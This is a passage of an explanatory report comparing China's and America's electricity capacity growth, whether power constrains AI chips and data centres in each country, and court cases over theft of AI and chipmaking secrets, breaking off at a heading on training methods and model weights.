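The EIA includes batteries in its capacity figures, although they only store electricity that other plants have generated. The NEA's total can't include many batteries, because solar, wind, coal and gas account for 527 of the 543 GW, which leaves only 16 GW for hydropower, nuclear and everything else. Without its 15 GW of batteries, the American figure is 38 GW. This is close to the 36.6 GW implied by figures that Electrek (2026) reports from another US agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

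Counting small-scale American solar, such as rooftop panels, lowers the ratio. China's figure includes rooftop solar, while the EIA's main series covers only plants of at least 1 megawatt. WRI, an environmental research institute, estimates that the United States added 6.3 GW of small-scale solar in 2025. Including that and leaving out batteries brings the American total to about 45 GW and the ratio to twelve to one.

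Both headline figures are gross, so they don't subtract plants that closed. This made little difference in 2025, when generating capacity grew by about 540 GW in China and about 50 GW in the United States. It mattered more in 2024, when the United States added 50.5 GW and retired 9 GW, according to EIA's *Utility-Scale Capacity Additions, Retirements and Changes by Energy Source, 2024*.

Solar capacity can also be measured either as the direct current (DC) that panels produce or as the alternating current (AC) that the site sends to the grid after conversion. The DC figure is usually higher. pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) confirms that the Chinese figure is in AC, like the EIA's. The American solar industry, however, often publishes DC figures.

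### From capacity to usable electricity

Solar makes up more than half of China's additions, and a solar farm produces far less electricity in a year than a gas or nuclear plant of the same capacity. Multiplying each type of plant's capacity by its capacity factor gives its average output.

The EIA's capacity factors for American plants in 2024 were 23.4% for large solar farms, 34.3% for wind, 42.6% for coal, 59.7% for efficient combined-cycle gas plants and 92.3% for nuclear, according to North American Clean Energy's *In July, Solar Provided 96% of New U.S. Electrical Generating Capacity*.

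Chinese wind and solar plants produce less per gigawatt of capacity. They supplied 22% of the country's electricity in 2025 (Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026)), or about 2,300 TWh. Their capacity averaged about 1,620 GW over the year, which implies a capacity factor of about 16%. The table uses factors of 12% for solar and 23% for wind, which give almost exactly the same total. Rooftop panels, less sunny sites and output that the grid can't take help explain the low figures.

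The assumed rate in the table is 45% for Chinese coal and gas plants, close to the rate for American coal, and 35% for the remaining capacity, which is mostly hydropower.

| Added in 2025 | China: capacity (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) | US: capacity (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, including rooftops | 315 | 12% | 38 | 33.5 | 23% | 7.8 |
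| Wind | 119 | 23% | 27 | 6.2 | 34% | 2.1 |
| Coal and gas | 93 | 45% | 42 | 5.2 | 60% | 3.1 |
| Nuclear | 1 | 92% | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Hydropower and other | 15 | 35% | 5 | about 0 | – | about 0 |
| Total | 543 | 21% | 113 | 45 | 29% | 13 |

China is adding twelve times as much capacity as the United States, but on these assumptions 8.7 times as much average output. China's new plants could generate about 990 TWh a year and America's about 115 TWh.

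The result depends most on the coal and gas plants, which contribute more electricity than the solar panels despite having less than a third of their capacity. If China uses its new fossil plants mainly as backup and they run at 25% of capacity, their average output drops from 42 to 23 GW. The ratio would be 7.3 to one.

### Demand and spare capacity

China used 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to China Information News' *2025年全社会用电量首超10万亿千瓦时* (2026). The United States generated about 4,470 TWh, calculated from EIA figures in OK Energy Today's *Wind/solar generated 17% of US electricity in 2025* (2026). China has about three times the American generating capacity but used only about 2.3 times as much electricity as the United States generated.

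China's electricity use grew by 5% in 2025, or about 494 TWh, which is more than a tenth of what the United States generates in a year. Industry accounted for a little under half of the growth, services for about 150 TWh and homes for about 95 TWh. The National Bureau of Statistics reports that electricity generation grew by only 2.2% that year, but its figure leaves out smaller producers and so misses much of the rooftop solar.

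American demand grew far more slowly, by about 1% in the first half of 2026, to 2,079 TWh (National Law Review's *The Grid's First-Half 2026 Fuel Mix*). That is about 20 TWh more across all uses, including data centres.

The NEA expects Chinese demand to grow by about 600 TWh a year until 2030, partly because of new computing centres, according to ITHome's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%*. To meet that growth, China would need to add plants with an average output of 68 GW every year. The plants it added in 2025 comfortably exceed this. Those it added in the first ten months of 2026 would average about 63 GW on the same assumptions, which is slightly too little, but the full-year figure will be higher because Chinese developers finish many projects in the last two months.

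Total capacity is also a poor measure of how much power a country has to spare at the busiest hour. Solar produces nothing on a winter evening, and wind may produce very little. ITHome reports that the NEA wants enough supply in 2030 to cover peak demand with 10% to spare, a small margin for a country with so much installed capacity. Peak demand in the summer of 2026 was 50 GW higher than the year before. The China Electricity Council, an industry body, expected supply and demand to balance nationally in 2026, but supply to be tight in some regions in summer (Webull's *China Telecommunication Union*).

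Each US region plans its own reserve margin, the spare capacity above expected peak demand. Utility Dive reports that FERC staff expected a better outlook for summer 2026 because developers were adding capacity faster and plant closures had slowed to about 8 GW.

### Why China builds faster

China decides to build electricity capacity before the demand arrives. Its power-system plan for 2026 to 2030, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, lists "electricity first" among its guiding principles and sets national targets for generation and the grid. The United States has no equivalent national plan. Private developers build when they expect to sell the power at a profit, and regulated utilities usually have to convince state officials that customers need a new plant.

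US electricity demand barely grew for most of the past twenty years, so slow building doesn't prove that the country can't build faster. When developers had a strong incentive, between 2000 and 2005, US gas capacity rose from 220 to 383 GW, or about 33 GW a year, according to the EIA's historical series. If those plants had run as much as combined-cycle gas plants do now, each year's additions would have produced about 20 GW on average, 50% more than the average output of everything the country added in 2025.

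Permitting is an obstacle too, as Aschenbrenner argued. In PV Tech's *Safe harbour surge sees US add 11.4GW new solar PV*, an analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie called it a "significant headwind" for solar. On 19 November 2026, the Senate approved a bill to speed up permits, and the solar industry was pressing Congress to finish passing it, according to Joule Post's *US Battery Storage Passes 200 GWh as Third-Quarter Installations Hit 14.3 GWh* (2026).

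China builds nuclear reactors quickly, partly because it has made the process routine. EIA's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026) counts 36 Chinese reactors under construction, about half of all the reactors being built in the world, with a combined capacity of 38.9 GW. Chinese companies use standard procedures for design and licensing, build reactors in batches of six to ten, and buy most of the main parts from domestic suppliers. Recent reactors have taken five to seven years to build, compared with a global average of about nine.

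The United States still has the largest nuclear fleet, at 97 GW, but it has no conventional large reactor under construction, Aris writes. TerraPower, an American reactor company, began building a 345-megawatt plant of a newer type in Wyoming in April 2026 and hopes to produce power by the end of the decade. But nuclear power accounts for little of China's current lead. All 36 reactors together would produce about 36 GW on average, slightly less than the solar panels China installed in 2025 alone.

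Finance is also steadier in China. The country's major power companies invested 598.7 billion yuan, about $84 billion, in the first nine months of 2025 (Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity up 17.5 pct* (2025)). The state owns most of the largest ones, so they can build for national goals even when they expect low profits. American developers depend on private investors and on tax policy, which can change suddenly. The Trump administration began phasing out tax credits for renewables in July 2026, and some of the American acceleration that year came from developers rushing to start or finish projects in time to qualify.

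China also makes most of the equipment it installs. Its factories produce most of the world's solar panels, and years of large domestic orders have helped them cut costs. American buyers pay tariffs on many imported panels, but solar is still among the cheapest new sources of electricity in the United States.

### Idle plants and long distances

Building ahead of demand leaves some plants idle. The average Chinese plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, about a third of the time and 214 hours less than in the same period of 2025. Adding solar lowers this average because solar plants run for fewer hours than most others, but coal plants are also running less. China's coal and gas capacity grew by 6.3% in 2025, yet the larger fossil-fuel plants generated 3.2% less in December than a year earlier.

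Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, told AFP to expect "plummeting utilisation" at these plants. He also warned that the plants could obstruct cleaner power, since owners and local officials may want to keep them running. But a coal plant that runs only a few hundred hours a year can still help the grid if those are the hours when demand peaks and the sun has set.

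China also wastes some potential wind and solar power because much of its best land for generating it is in the north and west, far from most of its people and factories in the east. When the lines between them are full, grid operators order wind and solar farms to cut their output, which is called curtailment. China's main remedy is ultra-high-voltage transmission, which carries power at 800 kilovolts or more. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, which cuts the energy lost as heat in the wires to a quarter. The China Electricity Council expects investment in these lines to keep rising.

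China's government wants the grid to absorb at least 2,800 GW of wind and solar by 2030. China already had 2,040 GW in October 2026, so reaching the target would take about 180 GW a year, less than half of what it added in 2025. The government also plans for 300 GW of batteries and other new storage, plus 160 GW of pumped hydropower, which stores energy by pumping water uphill. The United States had 55.7 GW of large batteries in September 2026.

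China could also generate much more electricity by burning more fuel and running its existing coal and gas plants more. These plants have a capacity of roughly 1,500 GW, so raising their capacity factor by five percentage points would add 75 GW of average output, nearly six times as much as all the plants the United States added in 2025.

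## Does China's extra electricity give it an advantage in AI?

China's extra electricity has given it very little advantage so far, because it has too few AI chips to use the power. The chips that Huawei makes in 2026 will need about 2 to 4 GW, including cooling, while the power plants that China added in 2025 can produce about 113 GW on average. American developers have far more chips but often wait years for a grid connection. Many avoid the wait by paying for their own power, which costs little compared with the chips. China's surplus would start to matter if its factories made at least four times as many AI chips as they do now.

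### Why American developers struggle to get power

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. It says the largest cloud companies could not get enough power to run the chips they already owned. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, new sites faced waits of up to seven years.

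Part of the cause is that the grid's mix of power plants has changed. Grid operators plan for the hours of highest demand, so they count only the share of each plant's capacity that they can rely on then. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts 84% of a coal plant's capacity, 78% of a gas plant's and 13% of a solar farm's. Replacing 1 GW of coal therefore takes about 6.5 GW of solar. US capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, but CSIS finds that reliable capacity stayed flat or fell. This caused few problems while demand was also flat. PJM now expects a shortfall through the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Future of Energy*.

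Gas plants would help most, but the main turbine makers had orders stretching past 2028. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, yet CSIS estimated that a developer who ordered a turbine in 2025 probably couldn't use it until 2030 or later. According to Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air*, transformers and transmission lines are also in short supply, and the shortages are unlikely to fully ease in the next few years.

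Two accounts describe America's power problem as more local than national. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that America has the electricity but can't get it to the data centres, and TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) reaches a similar view from grid data. Planning rules make this worse. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, utilities decide what upgrades a new site needs by assuming that every customer draws full power at once.

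Residents and local politicians have also begun to resist. The technology writer Azeem Azhar notes that some Virginia counties have limited data centres, and lawsuits claim that local moratoria are unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline in Faster, Please! People worry about air pollution, water and electricity bills. The evidence on bills is mixed. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use* that wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026. An independent monitor blamed data centres for up to a quarter of that rise, while some observers blamed the grid operator's faulty forecasts. But between 2020 and 2025, retail prices in states with many data centres often rose less than the national average.

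### The Texas pause

Texas had been one of the easiest places to connect a data centre to the grid. On 3 August 2026 its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection before any more could go ahead. By then customers had asked for 474 GW of new power, about 90% of it for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Thornton and Warner (2026), lawyers who advise the industry, attribute the order to growing scepticism among Texas politicians who usually favour business.

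ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, stopped approving the start-up of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) lists 17 sites that were waiting only for this approval. Together they would eventually draw 6.6 GW at peak, three times the lower estimate for Huawei's 2026 chips.

The pause is limited. The Texas Lawbook stresses that it "is not a moratorium" on building data centres. In *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT*, Bavto (2026) explains that sites already running can continue and that the order doesn't apply to parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. Sites between 25 and 75 MW can still connect, and in April ERCOT counted 157 of these, totalling about 8.8 GW of demand. ERCOT also asked regulators to let it keep studying large sites due to start in the first half of 2027,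 so that the audit alone wouldn't delay them.

ERCOT planned to publish its audit findings on 10 December and said it would approve no large data centre before the November elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. That delays most projects by months. The audit might help serious developers, because many requests for power are probably speculative. Developers had requested about 427 GW for data centres in Texas alone, nearly three times the grid capacity that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects all American data centres to need in 2030.

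### Why developers can pay for their own power

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Epoch AI models a typical American site with 1 GW of computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 14% to its power use, the equipment runs at 71% of its capacity on average, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

**1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 TWh a year, or about $590 million**

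The whole site costs $8.5 billion a year once the price of the chips and buildings is spread over their lifetimes. Electricity is about 7% of that, so doubling its price would make the site about 7% more expensive. A developer deciding whether to build has to pay for the chips too, so it should compare the cost of electricity with the total. theCUBE Research calls this comparison a trap, because chips are so expensive that electricity looks tiny beside them, and that is a fair warning for a company trying to cut its power bill.

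Waiting for power is much more expensive than paying extra for it. If the site were finished and full of chips but had no electricity, it would still cost about $660 million a month, so a one-month delay would cost more than a year's electricity. That is why xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rented mobile gas generators for its site in Memphis, even though they cost far more to run than a large power plant. According to Ostrovsky, the generators let xAI bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days.

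Power equipment is affordable as well. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates from the research firm Bernstein that generators and turbines make up about 6% of the cost of building a data centre, and transformers about 5%. But until manufacturers expand production, a developer who bids more for a turbine will mostly be getting one that another developer would have bought.

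Some data centre developers combine several sources of electricity. Meta planned a 2 GW data centre in Louisiana with two gas plants and 1.5 GW of solar power bought from elsewhere. Solar farms are quick to build, but the batteries meant to supply power at night usually run out after a few hours.

Data centres with flexible connections, which cut their use at the busiest times, need less new equipment because they can share capacity that the grid has spare for most of the year. A Duke University study, also discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, estimated that the United States could connect another 76 GW if new customers gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption, equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. The cuts would last 1.7 hours on average, short enough for batteries to cover many of them.

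It would still be hard in practice. Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. The US energy secretary's advisory board also thought flexible demand would help but that the country would still need more plants it could count on at any hour, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*.

Epoch AI thinks America will probably find enough power for its AI data centres. It expects their demand to reach perhaps 100 GW in 2030 if current trends continue, close to the 120 GW that all of American industry used on average in 2025.

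### What developers have switched on

Power shortages have not stopped the largest sites from growing. The world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In an Epoch AI ranking from September 2026, the largest site in operation was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW, close to the 1 GW that Aschenbrenner predicted for the largest cluster of 2026. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every ten months, it will reach about 6 GW by the end of 2028, short of the 10 GW he expected that year.

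Other projects have moved more slowly than their announcements suggest. OpenAI's Stargate programme plans more than 9 GW by 2029, but by April 2026 only 0.3 GW was running, in Abilene, Texas.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, faster than its power use has grown. Each year, computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 and power use by a factor of 2.3. Computing per unit of power has therefore risen about 40% a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of how fast AI hardware is becoming more efficient. A developer short of power can still expand its computing capacity by replacing old chips with new ones. This is harder for Chinese developers, who can't freely buy Nvidia's newest chips.

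### How much power do the chips need?

Graphics processors (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip, use only about 40% of a data center's power. Aschenbrenner used an estimate of 1.4 kW per H100, counting all the power the data center uses. Part of xAI's first Memphis cluster is close to that estimate. *Power & grid demand*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists it at 352 MW for 275,796 H100-equivalents, or 1.3 kW each.

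Ascend chips may need more power than an H100, and Nvidia's newest chips do, so the table gives a range of 1.4 to 2.8 kW for each chip.

| | Huawei and China | Nvidia and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Power needed at 1.4 kW per chip | 2.1 GW | 8.3 GW |
| Power needed at 2.8 kW per chip | 4.2 GW | 16.5 GW |
| Average output of plants added in 2025 | 113 GW | 13 GW |
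| Chips' share of that output | 2–4% | 64–127% |

Including other Chinese chipmakers would raise China's figure to roughly 3 to 5 GW. A million imported or smuggled chips would add 1.4 to 2.8 GW. Even then, all of China's new AI chips would use well under a tenth of the electricity produced by the power plants China adds in one year.

The American share is much higher, though the comparison is rough. Many Nvidia chips go to other countries, and data centres rarely run at full power. But American companies also install millions of chips from Google, Amazon and others.

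A separate estimate supports the conclusion that AI will take a large part of America's new supply. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, projects that American data centres of all kinds will use 649 TWh in 2030, up from 192 TWh in 2024. That is about 76 TWh more each year, or two thirds of what the plants added in 2025 can generate annually. In the forecast the report uses for the rest of the economy, demand grows by another 154 TWh a year. To meet both, the United States would have to add supply at twice its 2025 rate or generate more from its existing plants.

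Demand has not yet grown that fast. In the first half of 2026, American electricity use rose by only about 20 TWh. Smith and colleagues also base their forecast on expected equipment sales and don't examine whether the grid could power all that equipment.

### When would China's surplus start to count?

Building power supply faster than the United States helps China's AI industry only if China has more new chips than it could power at the American rate. Smith and colleagues expect American data centres to need about 17.4 GW of new grid connections a year. That much power could run 6 to 12 million new Ascend chips, or four to eight times Huawei's 2026 output. If China adds fewer chips than that each year, it could power them all even if it supplied data centres no faster than the United States is likely to.

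The power plants China added in 2025 produce about 45 GW more than the expected yearly growth in demand, which already includes some new computing centres. As an upper limit, this surplus could run 16 to 32 million Ascend chips. The surplus is smaller in 2026, and the grid would have to balance the solar and wind part of it with coal, storage or other plants.

Huawei might reach the lower threshold around 2030. It could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year if the generous memory assumptions behind the only estimate for 2030 hold. At 1.4 kW each, these would need 17 to 25 GW, or more if Huawei's chips remain less efficient than the H100. China could reach the threshold sooner if export controls loosened and it could import millions of chips.

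### Cheap power and inefficient chips

CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* argues that if China can build its own AI computing capacity, even with less efficient chips, export controls will change from "hard stops" into "cost taxes". The extra electricity that these chips need is part of that cost.

Suppose an American company runs a 1 GW site full of B300s, which need 2.8 kW each. A Chinese company would need 6.75 times as many of Huawei's 950DTs, at 1.4 kW each, to match the site's rated 4-bit speed. Those chips would draw about 3.4 GW. At the American price, the Chinese company's electricity would cost about $2 billion a year, compared with $590 million for the American company. Halving the price would save the Chinese company about $1 billion a year.

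That saving is small next to the cost of the extra hardware. On the prices assumed earlier, a gigawatt of 950DTs costs about as much as a gigawatt of B300s, so the Chinese company would spend nearly $19 billion a year more on chips, buildings and everything else besides electricity. Cheap power reduces its total bill by only 3 or 4%. Being able to get the extra 2.4 GW at all helps it far more. Getting that much power could take years in Northern Virginia, while in China it is about 2% of the average output of one year's new plants.

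Chinese local governments subsidise electricity for some data centres. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, after technology companies complained that these chips were expensive to run. The subsidies make it cheaper for a company to switch from Nvidia to Huawei, but they don't increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

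The central government also encourages developers to build where power is cheap. In 2022 it approved eight national computing hubs under its "East Data, West Computing" programme. Several are inland, close to the wind, solar and coal plants. Sending data east over fibre-optic cable is cheaper than sending the electricity there, and a training run doesn't need to be near users. The inland hubs are less suited to services that have to answer quickly. China can also send the power east, and had built 34 ultra-high-voltage lines by the end of 2023, according to Azhar.

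Some of this construction ran ahead of demand, and buildings and power lines don't by themselves give a country useful computing capacity. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that many new Chinese AI data centres stood unused, and cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. Many of the owners had little experience of AI, and some had built sites that suited neither large training runs nor fast answers for users. The 80% estimate may no longer hold, since by September 2026 Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand.

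### Has power become the main limit?

In the United States, Aschenbrenner's prediction is partly right. The availability of power now determines where developers build and often when they can start, and they spend heavily to avoid waiting. But chips are scarce too, and Smith and colleagues report that the supply of dies currently limits the market for them. If a lack of power had left huge numbers of AI chips in storage, buyers would probably have cut their orders and chipmakers would have had spare dies. CSIS's claim that cloud companies couldn't power all their chips may still have been true of particular firms and sites in 2025. Power could become the tighter limit later in the decade, since chip factories are expanding and developers are using up the easiest grid connections first.

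The prediction has been wrong in China so far. Rui Ma, a specialist in Chinese technology, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and found that people there treated energy as a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). Her impression fits the calculation above. Chinese developers could power several times as many chips as Huawei makes, but they lack the memory and 7nm wafers to make more.

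## What is known about the theft of AI secrets for China?

Courts have confirmed that engineers stole chip and AI technology and took it to Chinese companies or tried to start new ones with it. The best-documented cases involve chipmaking and the design of AI data centres. The evidence is much weaker for theft of American laboratories' training methods, which worried Aschenbrenner most. It consists mainly of a 2023 breach at OpenAI, which the company did not blame on any government, and the suspicions of unnamed insiders.

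Four kinds of secret matter for the AI race, and the evidence for each is different:

| What a thief could take | What it would give China | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic secrets | Better models from the same chips | The 2023 breach of a staff forum at OpenAI |
| Model weights | A finished model, ready to run | Claims by unnamed laboratory staff |
| Data-centre and chip designs | Better chips, and clusters that waste less of their performance | The conviction of a Google engineer in 2026 |
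| Chipmaking know-how | Newer processes and higher yields | Court cases over technology from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands |

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics processors run efficiently in the company's AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for about a year.

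Accounts of how much he took differ, partly because they count different things. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They claimed 105 of the documents were trade secrets, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. The "more than two thousand pages" in the government's announcement of the verdict may refer to those 105.

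The secrets fell into seven categories, all about building and running AI supercomputers. Some documents described Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for itself, and the machines that hold them. Others covered its systems for graphics processors and a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. Ding also took details of the software that lets chips communicate and the program that assigns work to thousands of them at once.

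This technology would help a developer get more useful work out of its chips, which is difficult for companies that have to link thousands of Huawei chips. But Google built much of it around its own hardware, so anyone using other chips would have had to adapt it. None of it is a training method of the kind Aschenbrenner had in mind.

In June 2022, less than a month after the first uploads, the head of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu wrote to Ding about a job as chief technology officer, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the following winter in China and joined meetings with Rongshu's investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for managing AI clusters. A Zhisuan document from that November said the company had experience with Google's platform for ten thousand chips and only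 needed to "replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

Google took 19 months to discover the main theft. It noticed some new uploads in early December 2023, while Ding was in China, and an investigator questioned him. Ding said he had only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his network history only after learning, at the end of the month, that he had pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. Its staff then found the earlier uploads, from 2022 and 2023, and camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge on days when Ding was abroad. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

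### Why the espionage convictions fell

On 29 January 2026, a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation. He faced one count of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of document. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. A court has since overturned half of the verdict.

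Both crimes involve stealing a trade secret. For economic espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. They don't have to prove that the government arranged the theft. Ding argued before the trial that they had to, but Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this, according to Courthouse News.

Prosecutors had a problem because they had charged Ding with thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence about the Chinese government came from late 2023. In November he gave a presentation that cited national AI policies. In December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that his product would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. A Zhisuan memo from the same month named government agencies and universities as possible customers.

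At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors replied that he could have had the plan from the start. They also pointed out that he had copied the files to his own laptop in December 2023, when his interest in working with the government was well documented. But Chhabria said they had never argued to the jury that this later copying was itself a theft.

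Later that month, Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or grant him a new trial, and postponed his decision on the government's role (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August he overturned all seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found that prosecutors had not proved that Ding, when he took the files, intended to help the Chinese government or knew his actions would do so. He left open whether Ding later hoped to help it.

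Prosecutors wanted Ding to spend nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). His lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Most reports put the fine at $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500.

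The judge has described the crime in different ways. In the August ruling he used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). At sentencing he called the crime a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint.

The Justice Department is appealing to restore Ding's espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing against his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. One of his main arguments at trial was that the documents were not legally trade secrets because Google had not protected them well enough. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. The jury was not persuaded, but if the number is right, it supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about weak internal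 barriers.

It is also unclear whether China gained anything. Prosecutors said the documents let Ding skip much of the work of designing a supercomputer. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them, and the defence later said Zhisuan was defunct. The theft convictions don't settle the question, because they don't require proof that anyone built something with the stolen files.

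### The October sanctions and China's denial

On 19 October 2026, the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme. Three of the four are investment or management partnerships, according to UDN's Chinese-language report *美制裁中國籍前Google工程師相關公司 北京促撤回措施*. MiraclePlus grew out of a Chinese branch of Y Combinator, an American start-up programme. Its founder, Lu Qi, is a former Microsoft executive.

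The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). According to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement on 20 November 2023 that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. The indictment and the denial could both be true if the affiliate never paid, perhaps because Google and the FBI uncovered the theft within weeks.

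These sanctions rest on the president's determination, not a court finding against the companies. The US Code's *Imposition of sanctions with respect to theft of trade secrets* tells him to identify foreigners who have knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. It covers only thefts on or after 5 January 2023, which excludes much of Ding's copying. The government first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian businessman and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

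China's commerce ministry declared its "firm opposition" to the US sanctions and threatened unspecified countermeasures. It said China's achievements in AI came from long-term basic research, investment, independent innovation and open cooperation, and had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). The ministry did not discuss what Ding did, and it would probably deny theft whether or not it had happened, so its denial is weak evidence. American officials also have a political interest in presenting theft as the work of the Chinese state, and the August ruling shows why their announcements need checking against court rulings.

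### Thefts from chipmakers

The record of trade-secret theft is longer for chipmaking than for AI. TSMC sued SMIC twice. SMIC settled the first case in 2005, agreeing to pay $175 million. In the second, a California jury found in 2009 that SMIC had misused TSMC's trade secrets, and SMIC then agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC a stake in SMIC. Both cases concerned processes much older than 7nm. The resemblance between the two companies' 7nm circuits raises suspicion of more recent copying, but SMIC could also have achieved it by studying TSMC's chips or hiring its engineers.

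A case over memory chips ended much like Ding's. In 2018, US prosecutors accused the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company, of stealing designs from the American memory maker Micron. Engineers had left Micron's Taiwanese branch for UMC, which was developing memory for Jinhua. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and a federal judge acquitted it in 2024. The courts therefore established that a theft took place but did not find the Chinese company that stood to benefit guilty of a crime.

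South Korean cases involve technology that matters more directly for AI. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing the company's 18nm DRAM process to CXMT, the company China now needs to supply its HBM. In December 2025, prosecutors charged ten people over a newer generation of Samsung's technology and said CXMT had used it to make its own advanced DRAM. HBM is built from layers of DRAM, so the theft may have helped China with its tightest bottleneck, though not with stacking the layers.

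The Dutch company ASML has lost secrets more than once. In 2019 a California court awarded it $845 million against XTAL, a firm set up by former employees who had taken its software for improving how chips are printed. ASML later linked XTAL to a company in Beijing, but rejected claims that it had been the victim of a Chinese national conspiracy. In 2023 it disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, but said it did not consider the loss material to its business. Stolen documents have not been enough for China to copy ASML's best machines, because making their mirrors, lenses and light sources also takes equipment and years of practice.

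Criminal cases like these are slow and hard to win. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped an economic espionage case against the Chinese steel group Pangang after 15 years. Sidley's note on the decision, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, calls criminal court "often the hardest and most resource intensive place to obtain a result". That case was not about AI, but when a company's AI secrets are stolen, the evidence it needs may also be in China, where American investigators can't collect it.

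### Training methods and model weights

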